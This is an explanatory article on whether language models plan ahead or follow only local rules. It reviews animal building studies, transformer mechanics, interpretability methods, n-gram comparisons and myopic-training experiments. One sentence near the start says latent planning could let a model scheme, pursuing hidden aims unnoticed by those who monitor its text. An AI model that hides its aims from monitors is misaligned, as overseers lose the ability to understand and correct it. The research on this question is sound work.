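# Whether language model outputs reflect global plans or only local rules

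## What local rules and global plans are, and how to tell them apart

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. This procedure has no separate stage for choosing an ending, a rhyme or the point of an argument, yet the text often stays coherent for pages. The model may have a global plan, meaning an internal state that represents where the text is going and that it uses to choose the words in between. Or it may follow only local rules, so that each token depends on a rule about the present step alone and the coherence is a by-product. The same question arises for networks that play board games and for agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by taking actions on a computer. The question matters in practice partly because,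 as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model able to plan without writing the plan down could scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims, without alerting anyone who monitors its text.

### Building without a blueprint

Biologists have a much older version of the problem. Termites build mounds more than 10 metres high, containing networks of chambers and tunnels, and no termite directs the work. According to Inside Science's *How Termites Build Complex Homes Without A Master Plan* (2015), researchers X-rayed 12 mounds from three African genera, then tried to simulate similar networks using rules that depend only on a termite's immediate surroundings. A simulated nest starts as one tunnel ending in a chamber. New tunnels branch off in random directions and to random lengths, mostly from the newest chambers. Each ends in a new chamber, neighbouring chambers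 merge, and the termites seal little-used tunnels. The researchers ran 500 simulations, which usually resembled the real nests more closely than two rival models did. Christian Jost, one of the researchers, concluded that there was "no need for a central coordinator or an explicit blueprint in the individual".

The claim is that these rules would be enough, which doesn't establish that live termites follow them. The model assumes that termites recognise recent chambers by chemicals that fade from the building material. *Modern termites inherited the potential of collective construction from their common ancestor* warns that several empirical studies have cast doubt on such chemical guidance, and that many simulations of insect building rest on untested assumptions.

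Biologists call the general mechanism stigmergy, in which the current state of the structure triggers the builder's next action. In *The significance of building behavior in the evolution of animal architecture*, Sugasawa and Pritchard (2022) describe its rules in the form "when the structure is in state X, perform action Y". Testing whether an animal follows such rules requires interfering with the structure while the animal is building it.

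Smith (1978), in *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp*, did this with an Australian wasp of the genus *Paralastor*. The wasp digs a hole and builds a mud funnel over the entrance: first a straight stem about 3 cm tall, then a curve that turns the opening downwards, then a flange, and finally a bell. The biologist W. H. Thorpe had proposed that wasps compare the growing nest with an inherited image of the finished one. The alternative was that each completed stage cues the next.

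Smith broke twelve wasps' funnels back to an earlier stage, and all twelve wasps rebuilt them. Both theories predict this, so the result can't decide between them, though it does rule out a fixed run of movements that the wasp plays through once. Raising the ground was more revealing. When Smith packed soil twice around each stem that was still going up, four wasps kept building until the stem stood at its usual height above the new surface, to within 4 mm. A wasp with a picture of the visible part would have done the same. But when he waited until the curve had begun and then raised the soil by 15 to 30 mm, four other wasps kept curving where they had started, and the bell ran into the ground before they could finish it. Height above the ground was the cue for starting the curve, but it no longer affected what a wasp did after that.

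Smith put more weight on another result. He made a hole in the neck of four nearly complete funnels, and all four wasps eventually built a second funnel on top of the first, rising from the hole. His explanation is that the hole resembles the nest entrance, so mud on its rim sets off the whole sequence again. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these wasps could not repair the hole from inside. The bell was too smooth to grip, and they could reach the damage for only a few seconds before slipping off. They also examined their nests thoroughly and spent long periods inside before resuming work, in one case only after 20 hours. Wasps that could keep their grip while working on a similar hole patched it. The raised soil is arguably better evidence against an inherited image, though it too comes from a few wasps at one farm dam. It also does not generalise to all builders. Sugasawa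 and Pritchard note that paper wasps use their cues more flexibly, and that biologists do not think nest-building birds follow rules of this kind at all.

Human speech is harder to explain by local rules. In 1951 the psychologist Karl Lashley argued that the simplest of them, the associative chain, cannot explain it. In such a chain, each movement produces a sensation that triggers the next movement. As *A Dynamical Model of Hierarchical Selection and Coordination in Speech Planning* recounts his case, people combine the same units freely, elements that are not neighbours can become associated, and speakers make characteristic errors of order. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* adds that typists and musicians often make the next movement before feedback from the last one could have triggered it. The errors are perhaps the strongest evidence, because a speaker who says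 a word too early must already have had it ready, or "primed", Lashley's term, which *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* uses in explaining such slips. Lashley proposed instead that a central mechanism excites the units of a sequence before the body executes them, and *Parallel Models of Serial Behaviour* (1995) held that later work supported this view. His argument counts against chains in which each link depends only on the one before. A language model has access to every earlier word in its input, so much of the argument does not apply to it, and the question needs restating for such models.

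### How a transformer writes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. The program splits the text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The list at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state.

Each layer changes the hidden states in two steps. First, an operation called attention brings in information from other positions, weighted by each position's relevance to the current one. In a model that writes text, attention covers only the current position and earlier ones. A feed-forward network then transforms the hidden state at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step either picks the most probable token or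 draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

A plan could pass from one step to a later one in two ways. The first is through the text, when the model writes an outline or a chain of reasoning and then takes those words as input. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call this explicit planning in *What's the Plan?* The second is through attention. The hidden states at earlier positions remain available, so a state that forms at the end of a question can influence a word ten tokens into the answer, although a state that appears at layer 20 can affect later positions only from layer 21 upwards. Planning in the model's activations rather than in its written text is latent planning, which Maar and colleagues call "implicit".

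Given the same text, the network computes the same hidden states, and chance enters only when the program samples a token. A model can therefore give weight to two possible endings at once, but it cannot pick one at random internally and remember the choice. Any random choice between them happens through the tokens the program samples.

### Why writing one token at a time is compatible with a plan

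It is tempting to argue that a system which only ever predicts the next token cannot be aiming at anything beyond it. The chain rule of probability shows why this doesn't follow. For any sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where the bar means "given". The probability of a whole text equals a product of next-token probabilities. This is an identity, and it holds for every possible distribution over texts, including the texts of an author who always settles the last line first. Call the author's intended ending g. Then the correct probability for the next token is

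P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(g | text so far) × P(next token | text so far, g),

with the sum running over all the endings that the author might have in mind. A perfect next-token predictor has to match this average, in which the possible endings already count.

Take a prompt that Hanna and Ameisen use, "Someone who handles financial records is", and suppose that human writers continue it with "an accountant" 70% of the time and "a bookkeeper" 30%. The article depends on the noun, even though it comes first. Because "accountant" always takes "an" and "bookkeeper" never does, the predictor should give "an" a probability of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and "a" the remaining 0.3. If it draws "an", "accountant" follows with certainty. Over many runs, the predictor writes "an accountant" 70% of the time and "a bookkeeper" 30%, exactly as a writer who picked the noun first would.

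Suppose a cruder predictor knows only how often each article follows "is", and that article is "a" nine times in ten. It would write "a" in 90% of runs and then need a noun that fits, so "accountant" could appear in at most a tenth of its sentences. Ordinary next-token training therefore rewards a model for taking the coming noun into account, because a model that doesn't will get the article wrong too often.

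The argument removes an objection to planning, but it is not evidence that models plan. It establishes what the probabilities should be, but not how a network of limited size computes them. A model could have learned from its training text that "an" tends to follow "financial records is", with no noun involved. The chain rule also does not address an objection about computing effort. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a system that takes constant time over each token cannot be reasoning in a principled way on its own. Maar and colleagues accept that this applies naturally to implicit planning, but they reply that simpler, heuristic planning remains possible, and that people still plan ahead when they speak even though their general planning is notoriously poor.

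### Three senses of "local"

Disagreements about whether language models are "merely local" often run together ideas that can come apart.

"Local" can describe how far back a rule looks. A short-range rule predicts the next token from a few earlier tokens, as a phone keyboard might suggest a word based on the last two. "Local" can also describe what a computation is for. In myopic computation, each step computes only what is useful for predicting its own next token, not later ones, though it can use text from any distance back. Finally, "local" can mean that the system has no goal representation, meaning no internal state that stands for a later word or outcome. A system without one improvises, choosing each word only when it reaches that word's position.

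A model that retrieves a character's name from chapter one while writing chapter nine isn't following a short-range rule. Its computation may still be myopic, because it uses the name immediately and need not represent any later word. In the accountant example, a model that represents "accountant" in order to choose "an" has a goal representation, yet its computation can be entirely myopic, because the article it is about to write depends on that noun. Computation can also be non-myopic without a goal representation. For example, a model might keep a running count of syllables through a line of verse, although only the last word depends on the count. It computes the count for later use, but no state represents any particular later word.

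A result about one sense may therefore have no bearing on another. Showing that a model uses distant context refutes the short-range rule but doesn't establish whether the model plans. Some researchers have tested for myopia by training a model without any signal from later words. A model trained this way with no loss of quality could still contain a state for "accountant".

### Forward and backward planning

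Most recent experiments on this problem address goal representations, which need a stricter definition than "the model seems to know what is coming". Hanna and Ameisen say a model engages in latent planning only if it meets two conditions. The first is forward planning: given an input of n tokens, the model must have a representation of some token or concept t that causes it to output t at a later position n + k, with k greater than 1. The second is backward planning: the same representation must also cause the model to output a context that licenses t, meaning earlier words that make t fit when it arrives. In the accountant example, a representation of the noun meets the forward condition if it causes the noun to appear two tokens later. It also meets the backward condition if it causes the model to write "an" instead of "a" before the noun.

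Maar and colleagues draw almost the same distinction. They define forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal token, and backward planning as using those representations to generate the tokens in between. They put the causal requirement into a separate notion, *successful* planning, in which the representations must help cause the model to produce the goal and the intermediate tokens must make the goal more likely. Because the representations need only encode a property of the goal token, the goal doesn't have to be a single word. In their work on rhyming verse, it is often a family of rhymes.

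The backward condition excludes cases where a model retrieves a fact early but doesn't use it to choose the words leading up to it. In an example from Hanna and Ameisen, a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may well have a state for "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", and deleting that state may stop "Austin" from appearing, which would meet the requirement for forward planning. But a model can predict "is" without having retrieved the city, so the early "Austin" state probably didn't influence that word.

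The two conditions together are weaker than what most people mean by planning. They don't require the model to lay out several routes to a goal, compare them and take the best, as a chess player does. Choosing "an" so that "accountant" can follow is enough to meet them.

### What each kind of test can establish

The easiest test is to try to imitate the model's output with simple rules. For example, a researcher can build a table of which word most often follows each pair of words, then measure how much of the output the table reproduces. A close match shows that the rule is sufficient, but not that the system uses it. If the match is poor, a slightly more complex rule might still succeed, so the test rules out only the rule that was tried. The termite simulations are tests of this type and have the same weaknesses.

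Researchers can also change how a model is trained and see what the new model can no longer do. For instance, they can stop errors on later words from adjusting earlier computations. This gives good evidence about what training must supply for a skill to appear, but less direct evidence about ordinary models, which may learn the same skill in another way.

Many earlier studies relied on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a given fact from a model's hidden states. Researchers collect hidden states from many texts, label each with the word that came, say, four positions later, train the classifier, and test it on new texts. If it does better than chance, the hidden states contain information related to the later word. Some studies have treated this result as a sign of planning.

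Hanna and Ameisen object with the example of a simple machine that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After it prints 6, its hidden state needs to contain only the number 6. A probe can still learn to report that the fourth number from here will be 14, because 14 always comes four places after 6. The probe can therefore predict the machine's future output even though the machine has no plan. A model that always prints the same token is an even clearer case. Text is less regular, but a hidden state that only summarises the words so far will still let a probe guess some of the words to come. A study can control for this by comparing its probe with a predictor that is given only the visible text. Even if the probe does better, the model may not use the information the probe decodes. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier work in which probes decoded information that played no part in the model's output.

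To find out whether the model uses the information a probe can read, researchers change that information and watch the output. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, perhaps the one about financial records and another about someone who studies living organisms, where the natural ending is "a biologist". The researcher then replaces one hidden state in the first run with the hidden state from the same place in the second. If the next word changes from "an" to "a", the choice of article depends on something in that state. Repeating the swap at other layers and positions shows where the information is. The swap cannot isolate a goal, because a hidden state encodes the topic, the grammar and much else, and patching moves all of it together.

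Researchers can run more precise tests with features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that responds to one recognisable concept. Hanna and Ameisen find features with transcoders, auxiliary networks that stand in for the feed-forward part of each layer. A transcoder takes the activations h that enter that part and computes a list z = f(Wh + b), where W and b are learned in training and f is a fixed function. Most entries of z are zero on any given input. The transcoder then uses a second set of learned numbers to reconstruct the feed-forward part's output from z. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and the researchers label it by looking at the inputs that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They can then set an "accountant" feature to zero, or multiply it, and check whether the model's choice between "a" and "an" changes.

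Steering means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state, or changing the strength of a feature, to influence the output. Maar and colleagues use a version that needs no transcoders. They write two groups of questions, each suggesting a different noun as the answer, average the hidden states at the question mark within each group, and take the difference. They then multiply this difference by 1.5 and add it at a single position in a new question. If the second noun now appears several tokens later, the intervention has reached a representation that controls the answer. If the article before the noun changes to match, the influence extends to the words in between.

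Interventions are the strongest evidence available, but they can still mislead. If deleting a state makes a word disappear, the model was relying on that state in that run. Making a word appear by adding a vector is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model responds to the vector, and the model may seldom produce a state like that unaided. Crude interventions can also damage the output for reasons unrelated to any goal, so Hanna and Ameisen repeat theirs on randomly selected features as a control.

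The remaining kind of test examines the text rather than the activations. A researcher cuts a finished text part-way, has the model generate the rest again, and counts how often it reaches the same ending. If it often does, the words before the cut already point to that ending. To test whether the model chose those words to lead to the ending, Maar and colleagues take the second line of a rhyming couplet, remove its last word, hide the first line, and let the model fill the gap. Without the first line, the model has no outside reason to rhyme, so if the rhyme returns more often than chance, the rest of the second line must lead to it. A shared topic could explain some of this effect, since a line about the sea favours certain final words whether or not the model was aiming for them. They therefore also regenerate the endings of lines that the model wrote after the same first line while they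 steered it towards a different rhyme. Both sets of lines have much the same topic, so a difference in how often the original rhyme returns is hard to explain unless the intended ending shaped the words before it.

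## How much of a model's text short word patterns predict

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a series of imitations of English. The first strung letters together at random, and later ones reflected how often each letter occurs and which letters tend to follow which. He then used whole words, and in the last imitation each word depended only on the word before it. Short stretches read like English because English writers use those pairs of words. But because words depended on nothing earlier, the text had no subject and its sentences drifted from where they began.

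Researchers now call this kind of procedure an n-gram model. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the model predicts the last token from the ones before it by counting how often each continuation occurs in a body of text. Shannon's last imitation came from a 2-gram, or bigram, model. A 5-gram model uses the four previous tokens. Longer runs include more context, but most long runs never occur in the text, so there is nothing to count. The usual remedy is backoff, in which the program removes the earliest token and tries again until it finds a match.

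An n-gram model is a purely short-range rule because it predicts each word from only the few words before it. If n-gram counts could reproduce a transformer's text, the transformer might be doing little more than Shannon's procedure on a larger scale.

### Rules that keep, drop or generalise

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how close such counts can get. His rules are more flexible than ordinary n-grams. Each one looks at up to seven of the most recent tokens and does one of three things with each token: it keeps it, drops it, or generalises over it, which means that any token may stand in that place. This loosely imitates what attention can do, which is to pick out a word, ignore it, or respond in the same way to many different words. The rule then looks for the resulting pattern in the training text and counts what comes next:

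P(next token is t) = (number of times t follows the pattern) / (number of times any token follows the pattern).

Rules that use different parts of the same context can give the next word very different probabilities. In an invented example, the training text contains "the tired dog" 40 times, and "slept" comes next in 24 of them. A rule that keeps all three tokens gives "slept" a probability of 24/40, or 0.6. A second rule drops "tired" and uses only "the dog". If "slept" follows 100 of the 5,000 occurrences of that phrase, the probability is 0.02. A third rule allows other words in place of "tired", so "the brown dog" and "the furry dog" also count. If "slept" follows 160 of 2,000 such phrases, the probability is 0.08. With seven tokens of context, there are hundreds of distinct rules.

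Nguyen trained his own models, so he knew what text they had learned from. One had 160 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and learned from TinyStories, a collection of about 480 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The other had 1.4 billion parameters and learned from 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. He then took 100 stories and ten stretches of Wikipedia that the models had not seen, with about 20,000 tokens in each set. At every token he compared the model's probabilities with those of every rule, selected the closest rule, and checked whether it and the model gave the highest probability to the same token.

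Short word patterns matched the model's predictions 79% of the time on TinyStories and 68% on Wikipedia. Nguyen measured closeness by the largest gap in probability on any single token. Adding up the gaps over the whole vocabulary instead gave 78% and 65%.

The share of a model's text that short word patterns predict depends heavily on how many tokens the rules can use and how they can use them. This table gives the percentage of predictions for which the rule's top choice matched the model's.

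| Rules available | TinyStories, 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | Wikipedia, 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all the rules | 30.0 | 55.0 | 69.6 | 78.9 | 67.7 |
| Best rule that only keeps or drops | 30.0 | 53.5 | 65.1 | 71.2 | 59.0 |
| Best unbroken run of recent tokens | 30.0 | 52.6 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 52.7 |
| Backoff (longest match, fixed in advance) | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 | 43.9 |

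A rule that uses one token of context, as Shannon's did, matches the model's top choice less than a third of the time. Agreement was still rising at seven tokens, the longest context Nguyen tested, so longer rules would probably match it more often.

He also tracked the small model through training and found that its predictions at first moved closer to the rules in general. Later they moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer, while still approaching those that use six or seven. The model seems to pass through a stage where it resembles a crude n-gram model. Model size made little difference to agreement over the range he tried. Agreement on Wikipedia was about 68% for models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters, although the largest was clearly better at predicting the actual text.

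### Picking the rule after seeing the answer

Nguyen's procedure starts from the model's prediction and then searches hundreds of rules for the one that fits it best. It doesn't predict beforehand which rule will fit, so the 79% figure doesn't show that a short-range rule produces 79% of what the model writes. Nguyen calls his account descriptive rather than explanatory, because an explanation would have to predict when and why a particular rule applies.

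Backoff, in the last row of the table, doesn't use hindsight. It is a single procedure, fixed before anyone looks at the model's output, and it matches only 57% of the model's top choices on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia. The full set of rules does better partly because of hindsight and partly because it contains more sophisticated patterns. A good method for choosing among the rules from the context alone might score somewhere in between, but Nguyen did not have one.

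With enough rules, some agreement is guaranteed. Nguyen gives the extreme case of a set with one rule for each word in the vocabulary, which puts all its probability on that word. At every step, one of these rules would match the model's top choice, but the match would be meaningless. He replies that such rules would fit the rest of the model's probabilities badly, while his own fit better as they use more context. On a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap, the average distance on TinyStories falls from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven. This is a fair answer to the charge that the result is trivial, but a distance of 0.27 still means that just over a quarter of the probability is on the wrong tokens, and on Wikipedia the distance is 0.39.

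The bigger problem is that the choice of rule could depend on text outside the seven-token window. Suppose a story established two paragraphs ago that the tired dog is afraid of thunder. The model might then rank "hid" above "slept", and one of the several hundred rules might also happen to rank "hid" first. The procedure would record a match with a short-range rule, even though the distant text determined the word. So the result doesn't even show that the model is local in the first sense.

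How well short word patterns predict a model's text has even less bearing on whether the model represents goals. A rule that predicts the "an" before "accountant" matches the model's output whether or not the model has already planned the noun.

### From single tokens to whole texts

Even when 79% of individual tokens match, a whole sentence is much less likely to. If matches were independent, the chance of matching 20 tokens in a row, roughly a sentence, would be 0.79²⁰, or about 0.9%. At Wikipedia's 68%, it would be about 0.04%. Matches are not independent, because easy tokens come in clusters, so runs of 20 are probably more common than these estimates.

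At each step of this test, both the rule and the model received the real text so far, so a bad prediction had no effect on the next one. The rules never generated text themselves. A program that did so would have to continue from its own choices, and every mistake would remain in the text it used for later predictions.

Nguyen prints a few passages token by token, including a story about a rhinoceros called Roxy who loves to climb. When the rules use only unbroken runs of recent tokens, their top predictions match the model's throughout "Once upon a time", on the later pieces of "rhinoceros", and on the end of "had never seen anything like it before". They differ where the story could go several ways. After "Roxy" in the sentence where she makes a discovery, the model's top prediction is "saw" and the rule's is "was". After "found an", the model predicts "unusual" and the rule predicts "old".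 After "icy", the model predicts "pond" and the rule predicts "lake", but the story continues with "hill". The predictions also differ at the start of several sentences.

One story is weak evidence, and some of these disagreements matter less than others. "Pond" and "lake" may have had nearly equal probabilities, in which case the difference in top prediction means little. Still, the pattern is to be expected, because much of any text consists of the remaining pieces of words already begun, set phrases, and function words such as "the" and "of", which counts of short patterns predict well. If a plan affects anything, it should affect the choice of an event, an object or the start of a new sentence, and these choices are only a small part of the text.

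### Using the longest match

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the arbitrary seven-token limit. Its method finds the longest stretch at the end of the context that also occurs in the reference text, then counts what follows it there. A table of all possible runs would be too large to store, so the method uses an index of every position in the reference text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other in the index, so the program can count them in a fraction of a second. The indexes cover 5 trillion tokens in total, although the main comparison used 360 billion.

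They tested this rule mainly on human writing. After removing documents that overlapped too much with the test text, they counted a success when the rule gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The longest-match rule succeeded on 47% of tokens, against 29% for a 5-gram model. When the match was at least 15 tokens long, it succeeded more than three-quarters of the time, but half of all predictions relied on a match of six tokens or fewer. The rule did well on the later pieces of long words such as "hippopotamus", on common phrases, and on names once they had begun. It did poorly on the first token of a name, where the answer depends on knowing a fact, which fits the pattern in Nguyen's examples.

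Liu and colleagues then ran the same test on text written by models, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Overall, the rule agreed with this text about as often as with human text. Such agreement is hard to use as evidence against planning, because people plan what they say at least some of the time, and a matching phrase elsewhere still predicts almost half of their tokens.

The networks also seem to predict text differently from the longest-match rule. When Llama 2 gave the correct token very little probability, the rule still predicted that token more than 20% of the time. Mixing the rule's probabilities with the network's improved prediction for every model in the main comparison, including GPT-J, which was trained on the same text that supplied the counts. If GPT-J were only looking up the longest match, this mixing should not have helped.

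In preliminary experiments, however, Liu and colleagues found that the mixture did not help with generating open-ended text and could make it worse, because the counts sometimes produced an irrelevant token and the text then drifted off the subject. Nguyen's token-by-token comparison does not measure this drift.

### Counting patterns in the prompt

The counts so far have come from training text, but a model can also pick up patterns from its prompt, which is how it can continue a format or code it has never seen before. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with artificial languages, each generated by a random machine with a handful of internal states. Each state allows one to four symbols to come next, and the symbol determines the following state. Each prompt held 10 to 20 strings from one machine, and the transformer had to predict each next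 symbol. The test machines had not appeared in training.

A model can predict the next symbol by working out the hidden machine, or by counting which symbols followed the last one or two earlier in the prompt. The transformer's predictions looked more like the result of counting. On the same scale from 0 to 1, a large transformer's predictions were 0.21 away from those of a 3-gram model of the prompt and 0.36 away from the true probabilities of the language. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small network that received only the 1-, 2- and 3-gram frequencies and learned how much weight to give each. A two-layer transformer was closer to a 2-gram model than to a 3-gram one.

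Akyürek and colleagues also looked inside a model, which Nguyen did not. In an eight-layer transformer, attention in two early layers gathered information about the preceding tokens. Attention in the fifth layer then retrieved the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the two most recent symbols in the prompt. This pattern is consistent with a mechanism for computing 3-gram counts, and probes could read the corresponding frequencies from the hidden states. Neither observation proves that the model uses those frequencies, but together with the similarity of the predictions, they are stronger evidence than matching outputs alone.

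This case comes from a very particular setting, though. In these languages, the next symbol depends only on the current state, the symbols have no meaning, and each string stops at an arbitrary length, so a model has no ending to aim for and nothing to plan. The mechanism is also only partly local. It matches a pattern two symbols long, but it searches the whole prompt for copies, and the prompts averaged about 380 symbols.

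Engineers rely on the same regularity to speed up large models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method in which the program stores n-grams from the prompt and the text so far.

When the last few tokens match a stored sequence, the program proposes the tokens that followed that sequence before. The large model then checks the proposal and discards whatever it would not have written. The method makes generation 1.5 to 2 times faster and works best on code, structured data and prompts that repeat themselves. Short patterns evidently predict a useful share of such output, though not all of it.

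### Larger models

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these comparisons to larger models, using different tests from Nguyen's. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined models of up to 12 billion parameters at many points in training. They tried to predict the probability a model gives each word from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. For each model at each point in training, they fitted a single weighting of the three and applied it to every word, so they could not pick a new rule to suit each prediction.

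The three quantities explain up to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities, but this peak comes early in training, when those probabilities depend heavily on how common each word is. The share explained then falls, most of all in the largest models, though it stays above half. Not all of that share comes from short word patterns, because the similarity measure includes every earlier word of the sentence.

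In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) also found that larger models match short word patterns less closely. They gave models from the Pythia family about 3,000 unfinished sentences and compared the models' rankings of possible next words with those of a 5-gram model. The correlation was 0.57 for a model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. They took their 5-gram counts from Wikipedia rather than the models' training text, which probably lowers both figures. Nguyen found no such decline, perhaps because a procedure that can choose a different rule for every token can accommodate changes that a single 5-gram score cannot.

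A more direct way to measure how much preceding text a model needs is to hide the earlier part. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They selected places where the model correctly and confidently predicted the next token from the full text, then found the shortest window of recent tokens that still gave the same confident prediction. In 75 to 80% of cases, the last 96 tokens were enough, even in documents of several thousand tokens.

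The selection favours easy tokens, since it leaves out every prediction that the model got wrong or was unsure of. When Vakilian and colleagues required the shortened text to closely reproduce all of the model's probabilities, not only its top choice, the model often needed much more of the text. The test also limits only how much text the model receives. The full network still processes that text, and it can do far more than count word patterns. The shortest window in the main test was 32 tokens, which is usually long enough for a rhyming couplet. A model could therefore plan the end of a line, and choose the words that lead up to it, without using any text from before the window.

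## Training a model without any signal from later words

Word counts test how far back a model's predictions reach, but not whether the model does any computation at one token solely to help with later ones. A model that never does this is myopic, however much of the text it uses. Researchers have tested for myopia by comparing a normally trained model with one trained so that errors on later words cannot adjust earlier computations.

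### How a later word adjusts an earlier computation

A language model learns by predicting existing texts. At each position, the training program calculates a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The program then works backwards through the network to find how a tiny change in each parameter would alter the total loss, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce it.

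A loss at one position can affect computations at earlier ones. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model may use attention to read the hidden state at "records" when it predicts "accountant". The loss on "accountant" then depends partly on what the model computed at "records", so training adjusts that computation too. Let θᵢ stand for the parameters as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The model uses the same parameters everywhere, but it helps to track each use separately. The training signal is then

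Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, where j is greater than i in the double sum.

The terms before the plus sign train each computation to predict its own next token. The double sum trains it to improve predictions of later tokens, and myopic training removes this sum. A myopic model can still read earlier hidden states through attention, but training treats those states as fixed.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) used this method to compare two explanations for why hidden states contain information that later positions use. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something at one position that only later positions need. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the information most useful at the current position also happens to help at later ones. For example, if a model works out who "she" is in order to predict the next verb, every later position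 can use that information too.

Only the double sum rewards pre-caching, so a myopic model has to rely on breadcrumbs. A model is myopic if, with all earlier hidden states held fixed, no other parameters would predict the immediate next tokens better. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to such a model, but the proof assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of real networks. They define the myopia gap as the lowest loss a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss any model with the same design can reach. In practice, they estimate the gap by training a myopic model and an ordinary one, then subtracting the ordinary model's loss from the myopic model's.

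### A task that needs preparation

Wu and colleagues began with an artificial task in which preparation should help a great deal. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It must output

yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0, and

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1.

The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, but it may be part of the answer at any of the next ten positions. The transformer had two layers. An efficient solution computes each sine in the first layer as its number arrives, then adds up the previous ten in the second. A model that doesn't compute the sines in advance has to compute all ten in a single layer when the answer requires their sum.

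The table gives each model's error on this task, divided by p. For comparison, a program that always answers 0 scores 1.26.

| Model | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic training | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models do little better than always answering 0, and no better when p = 1. The normal model pre-caches even when most of the sines it computes are never used. At p = 0.01, there is a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine, yet the model's error is still low. Probes could also recover the current number's sine from the model's hidden state after the first layer. The probes could not have calculated the sine themselves, because they could only take weighted sums, and a number has almost no linear relationship with the sine of ten times that number.

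In a less contrived example, Wu and colleagues trained models with the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, the normal model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. They also tried padding shorter numbers with zeros. Predicting the next padding zero takes almost no computation, so a model could use those positions to work on the multiplication. With more padding, the normal model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the myopic model's training did not reward using the extra positions, and that the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

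Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task rewards it enough. Ordinary text might not.

### What GPT-2 loses without the signal

Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million stretches of text, each cut to 64 tokens. The normal model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40. They also trained a version that predicted each token from only the one before it, as Shannon's last imitation of English did, and it reached a loss of 5.33.

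Access to earlier text thus lowers the normal model's loss by 5.33 − 3.28 = 2.05. The myopic model achieves all but 0.12 of that reduction, or about 94%. The normal model typically assigns the actual next token about 7.8 times the probability that the single-token version does (e^2.05), but only 1.13 times the probability that the myopic model does (e^0.12). Most of the benefit of context in this experiment seems to come from breadcrumbs.

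The myopic model did better than the ordinarily trained model at the start of a passage, where it could devote all its computation to the next token. It fell behind later in the passage, where earlier positions could have prepared more useful information.

A small gap could still be consistent with a lot of preparation, because an ordinary model might lose accuracy on the present token and gain almost exactly as much on later ones. Wu and colleagues checked for this by training another model that took its earlier hidden states from a frozen copy of the normal model. Since nothing later depended on the new model's own hidden states, training optimized them only for predicting the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normal model's, so the normal model seems to lose very little accuracy on the present token.

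The 6% figure does not measure the share of GPT-2's computation that goes into preparation. A normal model may prepare something in advance that a myopic model works out later, and the gap between them would not reflect this. The figure is also an average over all tokens, so a few could depend heavily on pre-caching without changing it much.

### Whether the gap grows with size

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size. They conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models.

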